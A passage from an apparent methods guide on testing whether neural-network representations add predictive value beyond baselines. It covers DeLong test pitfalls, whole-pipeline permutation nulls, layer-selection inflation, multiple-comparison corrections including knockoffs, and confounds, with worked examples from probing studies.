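If the representation adds nothing, a well-fitted joint model gives it almost no weight and ranks the records almost exactly as the baseline does. The difference in AUC and its standard error then both shrink towards zero. *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) showed that their ratio is not normally distributed, and that the DeLong test therefore misses small and moderate improvements. *Comparing ROC curves derived from regression models* (Seshan, Gonen and Begg) traced the problem to serious bias in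 both the difference and its estimated variance.

Chen and colleagues point out that the simulations by Demler and colleagues scored the models on their own training data, whereas the DeLong test is meant for two fixed models and independent test data. In their own simulations, which used the test as intended, its false-positive rate was close to 5%. However, they generated the two models' scores directly instead of fitting nested models. The DeLong test also compares the performance of the two trained models, which is different from testing whether the representation carries information. Even a useless representation usually adds a little noise to the joint model, which lowers its AUC on new data. The test can therefore miss a representation that carries information but also causes some overfitting.

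Under cross-validation, the test can instead produce too many false positives. Zeng and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 21% when they applied it to the pooled records from ten folds, because the test does not account for the dependence between them. Their models were not nested, so this problem is separate from the one that nesting causes.

Demler and colleagues recommend testing whether the new predictor is associated with the outcome once the existing predictors are in the model, and estimating the change in AUC only if it is. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* likewise advises against requiring both this test and a test of the change in AUC to be significant, because that only lowers the chance of detecting an improvement.

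This advice is better suited to testing one new blood marker than 4,096 activations. Chen and colleagues used the likelihood-ratio test, a standard test of association, and found a false-positive rate of 10.3% with 16 predictors and 90 patients, but 5.5% with 960 patients. The test also assumes independent records, and its usual form does not apply to a penalised probe. For probes, it is safer to compute the conditional gain in log loss on each withheld entity and test those gains as above.

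### Rerunning the whole pipeline

Another way to test a gain is to build data in which the representation adds nothing and run the entire analysis on them. The researcher keeps each record's label and baseline features but swaps activations between records of the same entity that have similar baseline features. Every later step then runs again, including scaling, tuning, training and scoring. If the original analysis picked the best layer, each rerun has to pick its own. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, do this when they compare two models, taking the most similar pair of layers anew in every shuffle. If $b$ of $B$ reruns produce a gain at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

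$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

The researcher needs reruns in which the baseline still predicts the label but the representation adds nothing to it. Shuffling the labels would be simpler, but it would also stop the baseline from predicting them.

This test can give a very small p-value even with only eight entities, because it shuffles thousands of records. A small p-value is evidence that the representation adds something within those eight, but it does not establish that the gain would recur on a ninth.

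Jonnalagedda and colleagues used a whole-pipeline null to judge a probe trained on statistics instead of activations. They wanted to know which corporate actions, such as completing an acquisition, directly affect which items in a company's accounts. Experts had labelled 651 action-item pairs as direct or not direct. The probe, a set of boosted decision trees, used 78 statistics about each pair to predict the label for actions absent from its training data. Its AUC was 0.841, compared with 0.824 for the best single statistic, a correlation between the action and later values of the item. Both AUCs are based on comparisons between items within the same action.

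For the null, the researchers shifted each company's actions by at least five quarters, wrapping around at the end of the record. This preserves which companies take which actions and changes only the timing. They then recomputed all 78 statistics and retrained the probe with each action withheld in turn, and did this 40 times.

| | Probe on 78 statistics | Best single statistic |
|---|---|---|
| AUC on the real data (90% interval) | 0.841 (0.799 to 0.880) | 0.824 (0.780 to 0.865) |
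| Average AUC on shifted data | 0.698 | 0.587 |
| Excess over its own null | 0.143 | 0.237 |
| AUC after ranking within each item | 0.681 (0.632 to 0.733) | 0.643 (0.585 to 0.698) |

The probe's lead of 0.017 is therefore poor evidence that the other 77 statistics contain more information about the effects of actions. The probe still reached about 0.70 with the timing destroyed. It may have learned to recognise items that experts often label as direct, since a predictor using only how often experts gave an item that label for other actions has an AUC of 0.860. Ranking pairs within each item removes that advantage, and the probe then leads by 0.038.

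Neither lead is conclusive. The intervals overlap, but overlap is a weak test when both methods are tested on the same actions. Resampling the actions and recording the difference between the two methods each time would give an interval for the lead itself. The 0.824 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the labels to choose among eight ways of preparing the data for that statistic.

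The result also depends on the choice of shuffle. A simpler test on the same data had an AUC of 0.658. Shuffling the labels within each action gave an average of 0.501, while shifting the timing by at least five quarters gave 0.538. Shifting everything by just one quarter gave 0.627 to 0.675, because the real effects were still within the four quarters that the test examined. A good null completely breaks the link being tested and changes as little else as possible.

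### Reporting an inconclusive gain

For the eight entities, a researcher could report that the representation raised accuracy by 0.03 on average and helped on six of the eight, with a 95% interval of 0.000 to 0.057, or −0.009 to 0.069 after allowing for shared training data. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain twice as large as the estimate, so the two-sided p-value of 0.055 does not show that the gain is zero. Listing all eight gains lets readers see that no single entity produced the result, since the mean stays between 0.024 and 0.037 whichever entity is left out.

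When a test finds no significant gain, an interval can still show how large a gain the data allow. *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma* examines whether indices from a routine blood count improve a diagnostic model. None was significant, and the study gives intervals for the change in AUC. It warns that these intervals are approximate, because Demler and colleagues, whose advice it follows, did not check their accuracy for predictors that add nothing.

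To claim that a gain is negligible, a researcher has to decide beforehand what size would matter, then show that the interval excludes it. Suppose a gain of 0.02 would justify using the probe. If the eight gains had averaged zero with the same spread, the t-test interval would have run from −0.027 to 0.027, which would not have ruled out a gain that large.

The same spread indicates how many entities a follow-up would need. A t-test at the 5% level needs about a dozen entities for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.03, and almost 40 for a true gain of 0.015. Both figures assume the gains are independent, so a study whose folds share training data would need more entities.

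## Correcting for many comparisons

The eight gains in the previous section came from one probe on one layer, but few studies are that small. A researcher who tests for a gain over two baselines at 24 layers of three models, for five properties, runs 720 tests. If the activations add nothing anywhere, an average of 36 of those tests will still show a gain at the 5% level. Some studies are much larger. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 16 language models. Across those models, 11 tasks, 12 layers, three kinds of prompt, and either no worked examples or three, they had 12,672 combinations to choose from.

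### How picking the best layer inflates a result

Suppose the activations add nothing at any of 24 layers, and the measured gain at each has a standard error of 0.011, as it did with the eight entities. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 24 gains will average about 0.02 from noise alone, so a researcher who reports only that layer will report a gain that doesn't exist.

Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured what this practice adds to published-style results. They probed every stage of six models of brain recordings, each with trained and with random weights, on three datasets. For each of these 36 cases they computed

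$$\pi = \max_s M_s^{\text{test}} - M_{\hat{s}}^{\text{test}},$$

where $M_s^{\text{test}}$ is the test score at layer $s$, and $\hat{s}$ is the layer with the best score on validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In nine cases it also reversed a conclusion. An intermediate layer picked on test data seemed to beat the last layer, but the one picked on validation data scored more than 0.01 below it.

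This difference can't be negative, and only part of it is inflation. It also includes the loss when noise in the validation data leads to choosing a layer that really is worse. The difference was largest for detecting Alzheimer's disease, where each person has a single label and the test set has only four people. It averaged 0.075 there, compared with 0.016 and 0.011 for the two datasets on imagined movement.

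The inflation from picking the best layer can be small when there are more entities. Acharya and colleagues had 405 to 757 different words per task, and the best layer's accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 higher than that of a layer chosen on other words. Picking the best layer also raises the score less when the layers perform similarly. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports that the top three layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on its main measure, but even so, nine of 12 models scored lower on the test split than on the data used to pick the layer.

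### Choosing first or correcting afterwards

Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer on separate data and running one test, or by testing every layer and correcting the p-values.

Choosing a layer before testing suits the claim that a model's activations add something to the baseline. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, picks one of 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data, so the choice can't bias results on the evaluation sets. With few entities, nested cross-validation also prevents this bias, and the eight gains can then be combined in a single test.

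This removes the bias but not the noise. On one model and dataset, Jeon and colleagues found that trained weights beat random ones by 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because validation scores were nearly tied and the two runs selected different layers.

A claim about where in the network the information is requires testing every layer. This approach uses all the data for each test, but correcting for the number of layers means that each layer needs stronger evidence. Many studies need both to choose layers on separate data and to correct for multiple comparisons, because they still test several models and properties after choosing one layer per model.

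### Deciding which tests belong together

A correction depends on how many tests it covers, so researchers should define the set of tests, called the family, before seeing any results. A workable rule is to put two tests in the same family if the researchers would cite either one alone as support for the same claim. For the claim that some layer carries information beyond word counts, the family includes every layer tested, even those the researchers later drop.

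A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction. For example, a researcher would falsely claim that the activations beat all three baselines only if all three tests succeeded, whether those successes were real or false, so adding baselines makes a false claim less likely.

Published studies differ in which tests they correct together. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) runs a permutation test at each layer and corrects across layers. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compares every pair of layers in 416 brain regions and corrects across regions, but separately for each pair. A 12-layer model has 66 pairs. Even if no layers differed, each pair could have a 5% chance of a false finding somewhere in the brain, so about three pairs might show one. The correction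 is therefore sound for a pair chosen in advance, but not for selecting pairs because they have significant regions.

Acharya and colleagues registered their decision criteria in advance, but for one result they corrected across only four of their eleven tasks. They chose the four where accuracy depended most on whether the prompt asked about the property. Choosing tests by their results is usually a mistake, but it is less worrying here because the choice used averages over the 16 models, while the tests concerned whether the effect grew with model size. Jeon and colleagues adopted their rule for choosing layers after seeing the first results, so they describe their study as exploratory.

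### Four corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose a family has $m$ tests, with p-values sorted from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$. Each procedure below rejects some of the null hypotheses, that is, declares the corresponding gains significant at level $\alpha$.

- Bonferroni rejects every test with $p \le \alpha/m$.
- Holm compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first failure and rejects everything before it.
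- Benjamini-Hochberg finds the largest rank $i$ with $p_{(i)} \le i\alpha/m$ and rejects the tests ranked 1 to $i$.
- Benjamini-Yekutieli does the same with $p_{(i)} \le i\alpha/(mH_m)$, where $H_m = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$.

The table applies them to ten p-values at the 5% level, for which $H_{10}$ is 2.93.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
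|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0119 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
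| 9 | 0.300 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |
| Rejected | | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Without correction, seven p-values would be significant. Holm starts from the smallest and stops at the fourth, because 0.012 is above its threshold of 0.0071, so only the first three count. Benjamini-Hochberg starts from the largest and stops at the first p-value that meets its threshold. This is the sixth, so the first six all count. If the fifth had been 0.027, above its own threshold of 0.025, it would still have counted because the sixth passes.

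Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false finding, regardless of how the tests depend on each other. With ten tests, Holm can relax its threshold after the first rejection because, if that rejection was correct, at most nine true null hypotheses remain. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler.

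Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all those declared. If none of the ten gains were real, an average of 0.29 of the ten p-values would be 0.029 or lower. That is 4.8% of the six findings, within the 5% limit. Raising the threshold to 0.041 would give 0.41 out of seven, or 5.9%, which is over the limit. The 5% applies to the findings as a group, and those with p-values closest to the threshold are the most likely to be false.

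This guarantee holds for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that it also holds under positive regression dependency. Roughly, this means that a low p-value for a true null hypothesis doesn't make low p-values on the other tests less likely. The condition is plausible for layers tested on the same records, since they usually succeed or fail together, but researchers can rarely prove it. The Benjamini-Yekutieli version doesn't need this condition, so it is stricter. According to *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of MIT course notes, both results also cover discrete p-values, such as those from permutation tests.

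### Using the correlation between layers

Bonferroni is needlessly strict when neighbouring layers have similar activations and therefore similar gains. A maximum-statistic permutation test adjusts to the similarity. With eight entities and 24 layers, the researcher should:

1. Compute a statistic $T_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ from its eight gains, such as their mean divided by its standard error.
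2. Choose one pattern of signs for the eight entities and apply it at every layer, so that an entity's gains flip at all 24 layers or at none.
3. Recompute the 24 statistics and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat this for all 256 sign patterns.

The corrected p-value for a layer is the share of patterns whose largest statistic is at least as large as that layer's real one:

$$p_\ell = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_k T_k(s) \ge T_\ell\Big].$$

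This correction controls the family-wise error rate if the sign-flip test's symmetry assumption holds for all the layers jointly. Suppose all 24 layers had exactly the gains from the previous section, with a one-sided p-value of 0.027. The largest of 24 identical statistics equals each of them, so the corrected p-value would still be 0.027. Bonferroni would multiply it by 24, to 0.66. If the layers were unrelated, the two methods would give similar answers. If the means were not divided by their standard errors, one noisy layer could supply most of the maxima.

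### When no layer can pass

With eight entities, the smallest one-sided p-value the sign-flip test can produce is 0.0039. The Bonferroni threshold for 24 layers is 0.05/24, or 0.0021, so no layer can pass. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, so no layer can pass under it either.

Benjamini-Hochberg compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.0042, so it can reject if at least two layers reach the minimum p-value, which requires positive gains on all eight entities at both layers. Benjamini-Yekutieli needs eight such layers. The maximum-statistic test can still give a corrected p-value of 0.0039 if no other sign pattern produces as large a maximum. A ninth entity would lower the smallest p-value to 0.0020, just low enough to pass Bonferroni. Choosing the layer by nested cross-validation leaves only one test, so no correction is needed.

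Using too few random shuffles creates a similar limit, but more computation removes it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Bonferroni correction across 24 layers requires at least 479. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used 200 shuffles and found the smallest possible p-value, 0.00498, for all five representations when predicting a numerical score. With a second set of labels, the study had ten tests and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, so 200 shuffles were barely enough. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) sets its threshold at 0.01/120, which a shuffle test can reach only with at least 11,999 shuffles.

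Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, measured how much an image classifier's activations for two classes, such as cats and dogs, overlap as the network trains. The study tested whether the overlap had changed for 45 pairs of classes, at five depths in each of five networks, over 11 steps between saved versions of each network, which makes 12,375 tests. Majhi applied Benjamini-Hochberg within each family of 45 pairs and found 2,707 significant changes, of which 2,026 were decreases. Only 254 remained significant under Benjamini-Yekutieli, all from the first pass through the training data.

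The other 2,453 changes may still be real. Majhi used a two-sided sign-flip test on eight sets of images, so the smallest possible p-value was 2/256, or 0.0078. With 45 tests per family, Benjamini-Hochberg can reject any hypothesis only if at least eight p-values are that small, and Benjamini-Yekutieli only if at least 31 are. The 254 surviving changes must therefore come from at most eight of the 275 families.

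Majhi assumes without proof that the tests meet Benjamini-Hochberg's dependence condition, so the changes early in training are the best supported. A smaller wave of decreases late in training failed the stricter correction, but it moved when Majhi changed the schedule for lowering the learning rate. Neither correction takes this evidence for a real effect into account. A maximum-statistic test might have kept more of the findings, but it requires the same sign flips across all 45 pairs, and Majhi had not kept matched permutations.

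### Knockoffs

When there are hundreds of correlated features, a researcher may want to know which ones help predict a label once the others are known. Knockoffs address this by giving each feature a fake competitor. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied them to SAE features of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative:

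1. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation out of 32,768. This step did not use the labels, so it could not favour features that happened to match them.
2. Each feature got a random copy, its knockoff, designed to have the same correlations with the other features. The copies were also made without the labels, so they can't add information about sentiment.
3. A single logistic regression used all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero.
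4. Each feature's score was the size of its weight minus the size of its copy's weight, $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$.

A feature that adds nothing is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless features score above $t$. For a target false discovery rate $q$, let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features that score $t$ or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number that score $-t$ or lower. The threshold is the smallest $t$ for which

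$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q.$$

With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. For the fraction to be at most 0.1, no more than 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

The method limits the average share of false findings over many repetitions, but the share in any one set can exceed that limit. It therefore doesn't support Enkhbayar's statement that researchers can report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The copies are also random, so another draw would select a somewhat different set, and the study used only one random seed.

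The paper also says the method makes no assumptions about normality, but it generates the feature copies from a Gaussian approximation. The guarantee requires that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution unchanged. SAE features are often exactly zero. The one with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, while a Gaussian copy would almost never be zero. A useless feature and its copy may then not be equally likely to score higher, so the true false discovery rate could be above 10%. Testing the procedure on artificial labels, where the researcher knows which features matter, would show how far the actual rate is from 10%.

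Failing to pass a threshold doesn't show that a feature is noise, so the paper's claim that about 75% of the features are noise doesn't follow, and its own counts suggest a lower share. There were 332 positive scores, so at most 180 were negative. If useless features score positive about as often as negative, they produced at most about 180 of the positive scores, which leaves about 150 features with some signal. Enkhbayar also interprets strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but chance produces negative scores, and the method uses them to estimate its errors.

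The test shows only that a feature is associated with sentiment after accounting for the other 511, although the paper describes the selected features as genuine computational patterns. A feature that responds to the word "awful" could easily pass, whether or not the model uses it to judge sentiment. To test for a gain over simple statistics, a researcher could include word counts in the regression and build the copies to match the features' correlations with those counts as well.

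### A confound shared by every test

Correcting for many comparisons reduces false positives caused by chance, but not those caused by confounds. If positive texts are longer than negative ones, any layer that encodes length can seem to encode sentiment, even after the strictest correction, and more data will only make the p-values smaller.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model failed on 61. They tested each of 24,576 SAE features for a difference between failed and successful prompts. They chose the Holm correction because they planned to interpret each significant feature by hand and wanted few false ones. It required the smallest p-value to be below about two in a million, and 146 features were significant after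 correction.

The feature with the largest difference had an average activation of 10.28 on failed prompts and 0.18 on successful ones. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, but in these prompts it responded to the phrase "the keys", where keys were one of eight objects that John might hand over. GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and on 19 of the other 255. The feature was detecting a word, but its association with failure was real, so the Holm correction did not remove it.

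The feature also did not seem to cause the failures. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed its contribution from the activations, the number of correct answers on the prompts about keys fell from three to two. They repeated the study with five random seeds, and the feature had the largest difference in only one. The high failure rate on keys persisted in all five, but each set of prompts used the same eight objects, so the sample for a claim about failures in general is only eight entities.

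A poor measure can bias every test in the same direction. Majhi's first analysis used a version of the overlap measure that grew with the overall size of the activations, and it found 5,633 significant changes, about twice as many as with the corrected measure. All 1,125 tests from the first pass through the training data were significant, and all wrongly indicated that the classes were becoming more entangled.

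Structure that exists before training also survives correction for many comparisons. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) tested whether suppressing groups of neurons changes the activity of others, using a Bonferroni correction to decide which links to keep. Untrained networks with random weights produced structures about as large as those from trained networks. For one design, five of the 12 structures from untrained networks were larger than their trained counterparts.

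Overlap between a model's training data and the test data is another shared confound. Jeon and colleagues compared models fine-tuned from trained and random starting weights in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in nine combinations, and five differences remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Two of those five were on datasets from a hospital archive that was also used to train most of the models, so this overlap may explain part of the difference.
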